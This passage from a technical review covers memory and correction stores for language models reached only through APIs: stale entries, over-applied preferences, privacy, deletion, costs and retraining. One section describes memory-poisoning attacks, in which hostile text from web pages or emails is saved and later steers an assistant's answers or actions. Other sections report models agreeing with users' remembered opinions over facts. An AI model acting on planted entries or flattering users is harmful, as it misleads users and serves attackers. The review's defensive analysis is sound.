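To replace an old statement, the system must detect that a new one concerns the same fact, which is easy only when both use the same name. Murshed repeated the test with later statements that used short names, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. The share of questions for which the current version ranked first fell from 97.2% to 16.9% with exact name matching, and from 85.9% to 51.3% with matching by similarity. Linking short names to a list of known subjects by shared letter sequences raised the share to 71.4%, and doing the same for names in users' questions raised it to 83.1%. This remedy suits facts about people and organisations, but not clarifications like "I wanted a synonym", which have no named subject to match.

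Deletion can also remove the wrong entries. In ERASE, a model reads the five stored entries closest to each new statement and keeps, rewrites or deletes each one. When Murshed's version was tested on 150 of the facts, 98.0% of the final answers were right with GLM-4.6 making these decisions, and 86.7% with Qwen2.5 14B. Qwen had deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention, and for 13.3% of the facts the search no longer returned any version.

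Marking entries as invalid avoids this loss, but the search has to use the marks. Graphiti, a widely used memory system, correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts, but its default search didn't use the marks, and only 59.3% of the answers were right. When Murshed changed the search to rank valid entries first, 89.3% were right.

A system can also tidy its memory between conversations. *MindMemOS* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system from Huawei that does this in an offline process called dreaming. The process groups recent entries about the same person or thing, and a model checks each group for duplicates and conflicts. In a second call, the model plans what to merge, update or archive. If the order of events is unclear, the system is designed to favor linking entries over archiving any.

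On the same MemoryAgentBench material, dreaming raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 63.5% to 73.8% on questions about one fact and from 11.8% to 18.0% on questions that combined several. With GPT-5 mini, accuracy rose from 90.0% to 92.0% and from 19.0% to 25.0%. Dreaming archived about a fifth of the entries. Liang and colleagues removed the dates from the retrieved text to isolate the effect of dreaming, so it is unclear how much dreaming adds to a system that already shows dates.

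### Changes that nobody announces

All these methods look for two statements about the same thing, but a later remark can make an entry outdated without mentioning its subject. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions having broken a leg playing basketball. If the user then asks for a commuting plan for the week, the assistant shouldn't suggest cycling. But a search by similarity will favour the entry about cycling over the one about the leg, because the question is about commuting.

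Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such scenarios, hid them in histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and asked three questions about each. In one, they asked directly whether the old information still held. In another, they assumed that it did, for instance by requesting a bicycle maintenance plan for someone who rides every day. The third, like the one about the commute, mentioned neither the old remark nor the new one. The best model answered only 55.2% of the questions correctly overall, and models often accepted the outdated assumption. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so models released later in 2026 may do better.

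As a remedy, Chao and colleagues propose checking related entries whenever a new remark arrives. In the cycling example, deleting the old entry would be a mistake because the leg will heal. The system would have to suspend the entry and find out later whether it applies again, which it can't do if its only options are to keep or delete.

### Remarks that become standing rules

A true, up-to-date entry can still do harm if the system applies it too widely. Someone who asks for a shorter email may not want short answers to everything. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this with 100 pieces of feedback that should apply only in some situations. One piece of feedback was to give code without explanations in reply to specific Python questions, which should not affect the answer to a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for analysing language.

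Stephan and colleagues put the feedback in the prompt of Mistral 7B, a small model, and told it to use the feedback only where it applied. They scored how much more closely its answers followed the feedback than its ordinary answers did, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was 0.68 where the feedback applied, but where it didn't, the answers still changed by 0.50 on average. Having the model first reason about whether the feedback applied cut this unwanted change to 0.25, but also lowered the score where the feedback did apply to 0.40. Their own method scored 0.56 where the feedback applied and cut the unwanted change to 0.15, but it trains the feedback into the weights, along with examples of where not to use it, so it can't be used when the model must stay frozen.

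Much more capable models still over-apply what they remember. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same request and remembered preference, but only one calls for using the preference. In one pair, the user wants advice on what to buy at a market, and the stored preference is for only hand-poured, single-origin coffee. Claude Opus 5 sensibly recommended a hand-poured coffee when the user had enough credit, but when the user could afford only coffee from the self-serve urn, it advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later.

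When the models chose from four prepared replies, they handled both situations correctly in 23.6% to 66.4% of the pairs. When they wrote their own, they handled both correctly in 3.6% to 18.3% of the pairs and used the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0%. These figures exclude replies that covered both possibilities ("choose X if you're alone, Y if you have company"), which some users might find helpful. A stricter instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's share of fully correct pairs from 17.9% to 26.8%.

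Better retrieval would not have prevented these errors, because a preference about coffee is relevant to any question about what coffee to order. When Lu and colleagues tried a relevance filter, it passed the preference in both situations in 98.6% of the pairs. The model has to determine whether the circumstances allow it to follow the preference.

### Agreement with remembered opinions

A remembered opinion can bias an answer that should depend only on the facts. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a short list of memories about a user, followed by a question. Some questions concerned a different area of life from the memories, and others had an objective answer that conflicted with the user's beliefs or self-image. Each model answered each question three times, and one bad answer counted as a failure. The median model failed on 53% of the questions with irrelevant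 memories and on about 97% of those whose answers conflicted with the user's views.

Pulipaka and colleagues searched for questions that would provoke the problem, so these rates don't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5.2 failed on 4% of the questions with irrelevant memories and 59% of those testing agreement, while Grok 4 failed on 86% and 100%. Removing the memories substantially reduced agreement, so the memories caused much of it.

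Filtering the memories by similarity reduced both failures. At the strictest threshold, the failure rate fell from 50% to zero for irrelevant memories and from 88% to 14% for agreement, but it rose from 20% to 97% on a separate set of questions where a memory was needed. Having another model select the memories had smaller effects. It lowered failures with irrelevant memories from 50% to 31% and raised failures to use helpful ones from 19% to 27%, but hardly affected agreement. The best compromise was a prompt that told the model to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's opinions as facts.

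More elaborate memory systems can make the problem worse. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) scored models on how well they avoided irrelevant personal references, repetition and undue agreement. GPT-4o mini scored 83.1 out of 100 without a memory, 56.0 with plain retrieval and between 40.5 and 46.3 with three specialised systems. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since a model without stored personal details can't bring them up. But GPT-4o mini's score for resisting false factual claims also fell, from 81.0 without a memory to 38.6 with plain retrieval.

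People's judgements could help set the balance. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a scoring model trained on users' preferences between replies that use the same memory in different ways. In principle, such a scoring model could pick the best of several drafts from a frozen model, since scoring requires only their text.

### Keeping temporary corrections out of the memory

Over-application would be less common if systems didn't store remarks that users meant for a single task. MindMemOS tries not to store them, and it treats explicit and implicit feedback differently. Explicit feedback is a request to correct the memory itself. A model reads the request, the conversation and the entries that may need changing, and searches again if these aren't enough. It then adds, updates or deletes an entry, or does nothing. It stores nothing that matters only for the current task.

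Implicit feedback consists of objections to the assistant's work, such as a rejected recommendation, that may reveal something about the user. The system looks for these objections in recent conversations and sorts them by how long they should last:

- A task-temporary correction applies only to the current task. The system doesn't store it, but may use it to remove an older entry that wrongly preserved a one-off request.
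- A scenario-specific correction goes into the memory with the conditions under which it applies.
- A long-term correction becomes a general fact, preference or rule.

A request to "leave out the jokes this time" would be task-temporary, and a request to leave them out of emails to clients would be scenario-specific. Storing the conditions under which each correction applies addresses the problem that Stephan and colleagues measured, but the model must still follow those conditions.

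Liang and colleagues tested this component on only one question, about which invitation a user would accept for a free Saturday afternoon when she wanted company without draining herself. The model first chose board games with two or three friends. After feedback that she found one-on-one plans easier than groups, it chose the right answer, browsing a thrift shop with one friend. That feedback nearly states the answer, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single case doesn't establish a general gain. They don't report how often the system stores a temporary remark or discards a lasting one, so the usefulness of the three categories remains unknown.

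### False and hostile entries

Some entries are false because a user was mistaken. In FBNet's test, feedback lost almost all its benefit when the advice was meant for a different error. Leading models also almost always accept a false sentence placed before a question, so one person's mistake in a shared memory can mislead everyone who asks a similar question.

Other entries are deliberately false. An attacker can plant them without direct access to the memory, because an assistant that reads web pages, documents or emails may save part of what it reads. The saved text can later enter a prompt looking just like a user's correction. By then the original source may be gone, and the new conversation may contain nothing suspicious.

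*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents with no defences. Their accuracy on ordinary tasks was between 91% and 97%, but hostile memory entries shifted their responses towards the attacker's goal in 55% to 67% of cases. High accuracy on ordinary tasks therefore does not show that a memory is safe.

The danger depends heavily on what the user asks later. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured the whole sequence, from exposure to hostile text to a changed response, with models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4. When questions were close to the entry's topic, attacks on what the assistant told the user succeeded 41% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks on its actions succeeded 3% to 66% of the time. When questions were on distant topics, the success rate never exceeded 5%. A hostile entry, like a genuine correction, works only when the system retrieves it, so looser retrieval also lets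 an attacker affect the answers to more questions.

The same researchers tried some of the attacks that had worked on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each assistant saved the planted text in 24 of 25 cases. Other published success rates may overstate how often attacks work on real systems. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that one well-known attack, with a reported success rate above 70% on most datasets, had been tested mainly in idealised settings.

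Defences are less developed than attacks. Filters for harmful content and methods that clean stored entries failed against that attack because the planted text looked plausible and harmless. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that defences against prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in text that a model reads) only partly protect memories. It also found that saving and retrieving entries more readily, which helps agents with long tasks, gives attackers more opportunities. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that few defences are designed for memories, although removing duplicates would defeat an attack that relies on storing the same text hundreds of times.

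A memory of corrections can be stricter than a general memory about what it accepts, because it only needs entries from what users write. Ignoring all other text would block attacks through documents and web pages. A hostile user could still add bad entries, but if each user had a separate memory, those entries would affect only that user's answers.

### Who checks the entries?

A false entry is easy to delete because the memory is readable, but someone has to find it first. If a service received 10,000 corrections a week and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, checking them all would take about 83 hours a week, more than two full-time jobs.

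People can't always predict an entry's effects by reading it. In TeachMe, a true stored sentence about animals navigating by magnetic patterns changed a right answer about gills to a wrong one. Some of the hostile entries in *MemPoison* are plausible individually and have an effect only when the system retrieves several together.

A system's own records can also mislead a reviewer. In Murshed's test of an older release of Mem0, the top entry's label pointed to the current fact in 91.3% of cases, but its text stated that fact in only 57.3%. The software had sometimes updated the label but not the text.

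Showing people an entry when it affects an answer may be more practical. A user who sees "Applied your earlier correction: you wanted a synonym" can object at once, much as TeachMe's users could object to a false premise. This spreads the work of checking entries among the people who best know what they meant, but they won't catch a false fact they have no reason to doubt.

It also helps to record where each entry came from. MindMemOS links each entry to the message it came from and records the speaker's role and the time. A reviewer who discovers a hostile source could use such links to remove every entry that came from it. To repair the damage already done, the service would also need a record of which answers had used those entries.

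### What corrections reveal and how to delete them

People often correct an assistant by explaining something about themselves, so corrections can reveal more than questions. For example, a user might ask for a commuting plan and mention a broken leg only when rejecting the plan. The moral questions that MemPrompt used as memory keys concerned marriages, lies to parents and health.

This information can appear in the wrong setting even when only one person uses the memory, for example if an assistant mentions the injury in a letter to an employer. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes tests for private details that appear in the wrong context and for preferences the user has explicitly removed.

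Information in a shared memory may also reach other people. *GateMem* (2026) simulates hospitals, offices, schools and households in which many people write to one memory and have different rights to read it. It tests whether an assistant gives useful answers, respects those rights and stops using information after a request to delete it. None of the methods tested did well on all three. Methods that retrieved selected entries still leaked information that was deleted or that the person asking had no right to see. Putting the whole history in the prompt often gave the best results on governance but used many tokens. This may be because the prompt then includes each restriction and deletion request along with the information it covers, whereas a search can return the information alone.

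The safer approach is to enforce access rights before the model receives anything. In *AIM* (2026), the search index returns private entries only to their owner. A model can't reveal an entry that never enters its prompt, however someone words the question. But the system still has to classify entries correctly. If it files a private remark as shared, everyone can access it.

Deleting a correction completely is hard because its content may be in several places. A merged entry may repeat it, a summary or guideline may paraphrase it, and an archive may hold the original. Graphiti keeps invalid facts and MindMemOS archives outdated ones, which helps with undoing a bad merge but doesn't satisfy someone who wants their medical history erased. A system therefore needs one operation that retires an entry but keeps it for possible recovery, and another that erases the entry and everything derived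 from it. Links from merged entries to their sources make this erasure possible within the memory, but they don't extend to backups or to a later model that a developer has trained on the stored corrections.

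## What can be done when the model is reachable only through an API?

MemPrompt needed only GPT-3's text replies, which is all that most developers building on a leading model can get today. Some other methods need more than text, and providers differ in what they allow.

### Four levels of access

The most restrictive APIs return only text. Others also return token probabilities, which show how likely the model was to write each word or piece of a word. Some providers offer fine-tuning, in which a customer uploads examples and the provider trains a version of the model on them. The customer can then call that version but doesn't receive its weights. Full access means having the weights, as with an open model such as Llama.

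| What the provider allows | What the developer can do | Methods that need this level |
|---|---|---|
| Text in, text out | Change the prompt, or change the reply after it arrives | MemPrompt, IKE, MeLLo, SERAC, DR-IKE, postEdit, MeMo |
| Token probabilities | Measure how likely the model was to give a particular answer | REPLUG |
| Provider-run fine-tuning | Have the provider train a version of the model on collected corrections | Ordinary training on examples |
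| Full weights | Read internal states, alter weights, train towards any goal | ROME, MEMIT, MEND, PENME, In-Context Editing, SLIFT |

SERAC is in the first row because its two trained networks are separate from the model it corrects. A developer may also need less access to use a method than to evaluate it. IKE only needs to send and receive text, but its published scores are based on comparing the probabilities of two answers. A developer without those probabilities would have to score the written replies instead.

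Providers can also withdraw access to fine-tuning. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July to those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Its remaining customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models keep working only until their base model retires, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is 14 January 2027. A developer who trained corrections into GPT-4.1 will therefore lose them and won't be able to train them into a successor through the same service, whereas corrections stored as text would still be usable after the model retires.

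### Training a retriever without the model's gradients

Developers usually train a component that works with a language model by calculating gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the error. An API doesn't return gradients through the model, so developers have to train the retriever with some other signal.

One option is to train the retriever on labelled pairs of a question and the correction that fits it. GUD-IR and SERAC's scope classifier both learned from labelled data. This training requires no calls to the main model, so a provider can't prevent it. But the labels record which correction people consider relevant, not whether it improves the model's answer.

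*REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) used token probabilities to measure that improvement directly. For a text x with a known continuation y, it puts each candidate document d in the prompt in turn and records P(y | d, x), the probability that the frozen model gives to y. It then converts these probabilities into shares:

Q(d) = exp(P(y | d, x) / β) / Σ exp(P(y | d′, x) / β)

The sum covers all the candidates, and a smaller β exaggerates the differences between them. The retriever's own scores give a second set of shares, and training moves this second set towards Q.

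The same method could rank corrections. Suppose three stored corrections are candidates for the question "What is akin to pretty?" The model gives "beautiful" a probability of 0.6 with the first correction in its prompt and 0.1 with each of the others. If β is 0.1, the first correction's share is almost 99%, so training would raise its score for questions like this one.

Shi and colleagues reported that their trained retriever improved GPT-3's language modelling by 6.3% and the performance of Codex, another OpenAI model, by 5.1% on a broad test of knowledge. This training needs the probability the model assigns to an answer supplied by the developer, which many APIs no longer provide. OpenAI's early models could return it, but the company's later chat models gave probabilities only for the words they wrote and a few alternatives, and in 2025 Anthropic's API gave none.

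Rewards based on the model's answers, as in DR-IKE, need only the text the API returns. DR-IKE trains only a single layer on top of a frozen text encoder with 29 million parameters. Nafee and colleagues trained this layer on 300 edits for five epochs on one GPU.

The model calls needn't cost much either. If each edit took ten trial prompts of 1,000 tokens, five passes over 300 edits would require 15,000 calls and 15 million input tokens. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Sol, so the input would cost $30.

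The requirement that is harder to meet is a known right answer. Users supply one when they correct a fact, but not when they write "I wanted a synonym." A service that treats the absence of a complaint as success will also count answers with mistakes that users didn't notice.

### What the added text costs

Prompt-side editing adds tokens to the prompt every time the system uses a correction. The table shows the cost of adding text to a million questions, assuming 30 tokens for each correction or demonstration. It uses the prices for GPT-6 Sol and the prices on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, which lists $8 per million input tokens.

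| Text added to each question | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One retrieved correction (30 tokens) | $60 | $240 |
| 32 demonstrations, as in IKE (960 tokens) | $1,920 | $7,680 |
| 1,000 corrections, full price (30,000 tokens) | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| 1,000 corrections, read from a cache | $6,000 | $6,000 |

The last row depends on prompt caching, in which the provider saves its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt starts the same way. Reading from the cache costs $0.20 per million tokens with both models. With Claude Fable 5.2, including a cached store of 1,000 corrections therefore costs less than including 32 uncached demonstrations that change with every question. Retrieving a single correction is still cheaper than reading the whole store from the cache, by a factor of 25 with Claude Fable 5.2 and 100 with GPT-6 Sol.

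The table leaves out the cost of writing to the cache. OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to write to the cache for GPT-6 Sol, so writing 30,000 tokens costs 7.5 cents, compared with 6 cents for sending them without a cache. Reading them back costs 0.6 cents. Two questions cost 8.1 cents with caching and 12 cents without, so caching is cheaper from the second question on.

That second question has to arrive before the cache expires. In 2025, Anthropic offered cache lifetimes of five minutes and one hour, and charged more for writing to the longer one. A busy service with a shared memory would easily meet this condition, but a service with a separate memory for each user might not, because one person may ask only a few questions a day. If every question arrived after the cache had expired, caching would make GPT-6 Sol's added text 25% more expensive.

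The order of the prompt matters too, because a cache can reuse a prompt only up to the first change. Fixed examples should therefore come first and the retrieved correction last, as in MemPrompt. If the prompt contains the whole memory, new entries should go at the end. If an early entry is deleted, everything after it must be cached again.

These costs have fallen. When OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would retire one version of GPT-3, the model MemPrompt used, it listed the price as $20 per million tokens. At that price, filling the model's 2,048-token limit cost about 4 cents, compared with 0.4 cents for the same amount of input to GPT-6 Sol.

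Longer prompts also take longer to process. With Llama 3.1 8B, Nafee and colleagues measured 2.0 seconds per query with only the new fact in the prompt, 6.5 seconds with IKE, and 3.8 seconds with DR-IKE, which uses fewer demonstrations than IKE.

### When the provider changes the model

The provider may change or withdraw a model even when the developer can't change it. MemPrompt's experiments used a GPT-3 model that appears as "davinci" in the paper's code and as "text-davinci-001" in a note. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for both, so nobody can now rerun the original experiments through OpenAI's API. OpenAI recommended davinci-002 to replace the first and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to replace the second, but later scheduled both replacements to shut down on 28 September 2026.

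Even while the model was available, its results could vary from run to run. At a temperature of 0.7, Madaan and colleagues saw ten-point swings on the moral tasks, almost as large as MemPrompt's gains there. A single comparison at that setting could therefore have hidden most of the benefit or made it look nearly twice as large.

MemPrompt ran the word tasks at a temperature of 0.7, but its 61-point gain on lexical questions is too large to come from swings of this size. Its 13-point gain on scrambled words would be less certain if those results varied as much.

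OpenAI now gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster change. Preview models may get only two weeks. The version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025 shuts down on 11 December 2026, after about 16 months. OpenAI previously recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as its replacement and now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol. A memory meant to last several years will probably have to work with several models.

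### Moving the memory to another model

A correction stored as a sentence doesn't depend on any model's weights, so a developer can give it to a new model straight away. An edit to one model's weights can't be reused this way, because another model has different weights.

The search index is less portable than the text. Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so changing the embedding model requires recomputing every key and choosing a new similarity threshold. OpenAI retired 16 embedding models on the same day as the GPT-3 model that MemPrompt used. A system that relied on one of them and hadn't kept the original questions could not have recomputed its keys. MemPrompt avoided this risk by using an open embedding model.

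There is some evidence that a store can move between answering models. *MeMo* (Quek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an embedding search over the same document collections with Qwen2.5-32B and with Gemini 3 Flash. Switching from Qwen to Gemini raised accuracy on all three benchmarks, from 50.7% to 57.0%, from 20.6% to 26.6% and from 37.5% to 46.6%. The stored text was therefore useful to both models, and the stronger one made better use of it.

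Stored corrections may not transfer to a new model as well as documents do, because a document supplies information that any model might lack, while a correction addresses a mistake that one model made. The new model may not make that mistake, and an unnecessary correction could cause it to change a right answer. Models also differ in how readily they accept corrections, so wording that worked with the old model may fail with the new one.

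OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests on the old and new models before switching. A memory of corrections already contains useful test questions, because every key is a question that the old model got wrong. The developer could ask the new model each question with and without its correction. If the new model answers correctly without the correction, the developer could remove that entry from the active memory. If it still answers wrongly with the correction, the developer would need to reword the entry. Testing a separate set of questions that the old model answered correctly would show whether the corrections do more harm with the new model than with the old one.

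### Using the provider's memory or one's own

Some providers build memory into their own products. Since 2024, ChatGPT has been able to save details from conversations for use in later ones, and users can view and delete the saved entries. This suits someone who wants to correct their own assistant, but the memory is tied to a ChatGPT account, so developers who call the API can't use it. It also gives them no control over the threshold, the wording of entries or the search.

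In September 2025, Anthropic added a memory tool to its API that leaves storage to the developer. Claude outputs a call to read, create, change or delete a file, and the developer's program carries it out. The developer can therefore inspect the files, back them up and give them to another model. But a file is read only when Claude calls the tool, so Claude may miss a correction that applies, whereas a separate retriever searches before every answer.

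Developers who store text with a provider also depend on it to keep the storage service running. OpenAI scheduled its Assistants API, which kept conversations for developers, to shut down on 26 August 2026. It scheduled reusable prompts, which developers could save on its servers, to end on 30 November 2026, and advised developers to move the text into their own applications. OpenAI announced both shutdowns in advance, so developers could save their text, but they still had to rebuild the software that used it.

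A developer's own store takes more work because the developer has to provide search, security and deletion. But the developer can then record who made each correction, enforce access rights before the prompt reaches the model, and test a new retriever on old questions. A developer who also uses a provider's memory tool can keep these options by storing the main copy of the corrections outside the provider's service.

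### Repairing the answer afterwards

A system can also leave the prompt alone and correct the reply, as FBNet does with plans. *Knowledge Editing on Black-Box Large Language Models* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes postEdit, which does this for facts. The main model first answers without any correction. The system then searches its memory for a relevant edit and gives the question, the answer and the edit to a second, smaller model, which either revises the answer or leaves it unchanged.

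Suppose the memory records that a company has moved its head office to Leeds, but the main model writes a friendly paragraph that places it in York. The second model should change the city and keep everything else. Putting the correction in the prompt might instead lead the main model to write a much shorter answer, especially if all the demonstrations are short. Song and colleagues therefore measured how well each method preserved the style of the original answer, and reported an average improvement of about 21% with postEdit.

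This approach also keeps the corrections away from the provider, which could matter if they contain company secrets or personal details, but the provider still receives the user's question. The developer has to train and run the second model, and users have to wait for both models.

Repairing the answer works best when the mistake affects only a few words. If the main model had wrongly planned a delivery route to York, replacing the city's name would leave the wrong roads and travel times. The second model would have to redo the plan, and a small model may not be able to. In such cases, it is better to give the main model the correction before it starts.

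### Hiding an answer without removing it

Some corrections are meant to stop a model from revealing certain information. Text in a prompt can make the model less likely to reveal it, but the information stays in the weights. The difference between suppressing information and removing it matters in machine unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never learned the information.

In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) tested whether editing methods could make a version of Llama 2 7B trained on questions about invented authors forget a tenth of them. Because the authors don't exist, a model trained on only the other nine tenths shows what real forgetting would look like.

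The researchers compared how strongly each model preferred right answers to wrong ones on the questions to be forgotten. A method passed if a statistical test found no clear difference from real forgetting (a p-value above 0.05). IKE passed (p = 0.249) when its demonstrations gave a specific wrong answer to each question, but failed when they gave the word "dummy" or an evasive reply. None of the four ordinary unlearning methods tested passed.

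ROME, which changes weights, passed when the new answer was "dummy", but it scored only 0.153 for general usefulness, compared with 0.473 for IKE and 0.614 for the model that had never learned the facts.

IKE passed the test without making the answers inaccessible. With its text in the prompt, the true answers had a probability score of 0.386, compared with 0.148 in the model that had never learned them. IKE also changed many answers that should have stayed the same. On questions about the remaining authors, its answers had an overlap of 0.290 with the right ones, compared with 0.976 for the model trained only on those authors.

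The model gives its original answers again once the system removes the added text from the prompt. A developer may be able to include that text in every prompt within one application, but anyone else with access to the model can call it without the text. Prompt-side editing therefore isn't enough for someone who wants their private information removed from a model.

Changing the weights doesn't guarantee removal either. Hossain and Kagal cite Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), who found that internal states and rephrased questions could still reveal facts that ROME and MEMIT were supposed to have deleted.

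### What access to the weights adds

With access to the weights, a developer can train a model to behave as if a correction were in its prompt. This is the aim of *In-Context Editing* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2025). If q is a question, c a correction and y a possible answer, training makes

P(y | q) as close as possible to P(y | c, q)

Suppose the correction is that Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada. With this text in its prompt, a model might answer "Canada" 80% of the time and "He is Canadian" 15% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on "Canada" would push the probability of that answer towards 100% and penalise "He is Canadian", which is also a good answer. In-Context Editing instead generates answers with the correction in the prompt and trains the model to produce the same range of answers without it. Qi and colleagues report that this reduces overfitting, in which a model learns its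 training examples too narrowly.

The trained model doesn't need to search for the correction or use extra tokens to include it in the prompt. But it can only learn to do what it would have done with the correction in its prompt, so if it misunderstood the correction or applied it too widely, training could make that error permanent. The correction also can't be removed by deleting a sentence.

Li and colleagues sorted the parts of user comments for SLIFT, a training system. Some are fixes, which are requirements for any valid answer, and others are optional refinements, which apply only under some conditions. SLIFT ignores parts that offer nothing to learn and uses the rest to train two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model.

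The first adapter, called the Generalist, learns the fixes. At each point in a recorded answer, let G be its probabilities for the next token. H is the frozen model's probabilities with the fixes in its prompt, and B is the frozen model's probabilities without them. Training minimises the average of

KL(G ‖ H) + λ KL(G ‖ B)

KL divergence measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are equal. The first term trains the model to follow the corrections, the second keeps it close to its original behaviour, and λ sets the balance between them.

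The second adapter, the Specialist, takes the task and the Generalist's answer as input. It outputs KEEP if the answer needs no refinement, or APPLY with a description of what is missing. After APPLY, the Generalist revises the answer once. The Specialist receives no user comments during use, so it has to be trained on past examples to predict whether a refinement is likely to suit the task.

The table gives average scores on *MemoryBench*. Imitation means training on better answers, and preference training uses pairs of better and worse ones.

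| Training | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Imitation | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| Preference training | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Whole comment, unsorted | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SLIFT, Generalist only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| SLIFT, both adapters | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Training on unsorted comments barely helped one model and made the other worse. This training method is closely related to the Generalist's, so much of the Generalist's advantage probably comes from sorting the feedback first. When Li and colleagues sent both fixes and refinements through the Generalist, Ministral's score fell from 53.2 to 51.1.

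The Specialist also needed KEEP examples to learn when to change nothing. With training on real feedback, Ministral followed 69.7% of the prompts exactly on IFEval, a test of detailed instructions. Without the KEEP examples, it followed only 57.6%, apparently because the Specialist made unnecessary changes.

The gains from real feedback were smaller than those from simulated feedback. Li and colleagues trained Ministral on 15,000 examples from WildFB and compared its answers to other real requests with the recorded answers. SLIFT raised Ministral's win rate by only 1.1 percentage points. Its IFEval score rose by 3.8 points, and its score on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed. Learning was easier in *MemoryBench* because the comments were simulated and the test tasks came from the same datasets as the training tasks.

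A developer with only API access could still use part of this design. The Generalist requires the model's full probabilities and changes to its weights, but the Specialist learns from ordinary text. A small separate model could check each answer from the API and either accept it or send it back with one instruction. Li and colleagues did not test this setup.

### Training a separate model as the memory

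MeMo also trains new weights, but in a separate memory model, and leaves the main model unchanged. The main model queries the memory model in ordinary language, so text-only access to the main model is enough.

To build the memory, a language model turns a collection of documents into questions and answers. It extracts facts, combines related ones, and rewrites questions that make no sense without the document. It also writes questions that describe a person or thing and ask for its name, and questions that connect several documents. Quek and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer all the questions without seeing the documents.

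The main model splits a user's request into simple questions for the memory model. It uses the replies to identify the person or thing the request is about, queries the memory model for any further facts, and writes the final answer.

Quek and colleagues used three benchmarks to compare MeMo with searches over the same documents. BrowseComp-Plus contains research questions, NarrativeQA asks about long books and film scripts, and MuSiQue requires combining several facts. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, first with Qwen2.5-32B as the main model and then with Gemini 3 Flash.

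| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | NarrativeQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word search (BM25) | 1.1 / 27.0 | 10.2 / 14.3 | 20.0 / 23.2 |
| Embedding search (NV-Embed-V2) | 50.7 / 57.0 | 20.6 / 26.6 | 37.5 / 46.6 |
| Graph search (HippoRAG2) | 56.1 / 66.3 | 21.4 / 23.2 | 42.2 / 57.0 |
| MeMo | 54.2 / 66.7 | 26.9 / 53.6 | 48.3 / 60.2 |
| Right documents supplied | 79.7 / 88.3 | 51.4 / 60.4 | 62.8 / 73.0 |

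The same memory model worked with both main models, so a developer could replace the main model without retraining the memory. MeMo's clearest advantage was on NarrativeQA with Gemini, but on BrowseComp-Plus it did no better than graph search. Quek and colleagues report MeMo's scores from its best round of training, which may favour it slightly.

MeMo was also less sensitive to irrelevant documents. With as many irrelevant documents added as there were useful ones, graph search with Qwen lost 6.2 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 5.2 on MuSiQue, while MeMo gained 0.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus and lost 1.8 on MuSiQue.

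But adding new information is difficult. Retraining on everything takes more computation each time, so Quek and colleagues tried training a second memory model on the new material and merging its weights with the first. For two equal batches, this reduced the total computation by a third, but accuracy on NarrativeQA fell from 26.9% to 15.8% with Qwen and from 53.6% to 34.5% with Gemini. The merged model still beat every search method with Gemini, but embedding search and graph search both did better with Qwen, contrary to the paper's claim that the merged model beat them all.

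MeMo is a poor fit for individual corrections because its memory model takes so long to build. VentureBeat reports that generating a full set of questions and answers took about 240 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, and training the memory model took another 180. A user who says "I wanted a synonym" expects the next answer to improve without waiting for another training run. Answers from the memory model are also hard to trace to their source, so a reviewer couldn't easily find and delete the entry that caused a mistake. MeMo is better suited to large collections that change slowly, with a separate text memory for recent corrections.

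### Using the memory as a buffer between retrainings

Madaan and colleagues proposed using the text memory as a buffer to prevent repeated mistakes between rounds of training, which could be a week to several months apart. Moving corrections into the weights at each round would keep the memory from growing indefinitely.

A developer who can reach a model only through an API may have no way to get the collected corrections trained into it. OpenAI's customers are losing the ability to start their own training, and a provider has little reason to train one company's preferences into a model that everyone uses. These developers have to keep the text store permanently and limit its size by merging and deleting entries.

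The proposal is more practical for organisations that run open models, but they shouldn't train on everything in the store. In SLIFT's tests, training on unsorted comments produced little or no improvement. Only the fixes, which made up about a fifth of the comment parts in WildFB, are candidates for training into the model's default behaviour. The conditional refinements would need some record of when they apply.

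Whether to train a correction into the model or store it as text also depends on the type of correction. "Akin to" means much the same for every English speaker, so training could reasonably teach it to the model. One user's mixture of Hindi and English should stay in that user's stored corrections. Facts that change often should also stay as text, because replacing a sentence takes seconds.

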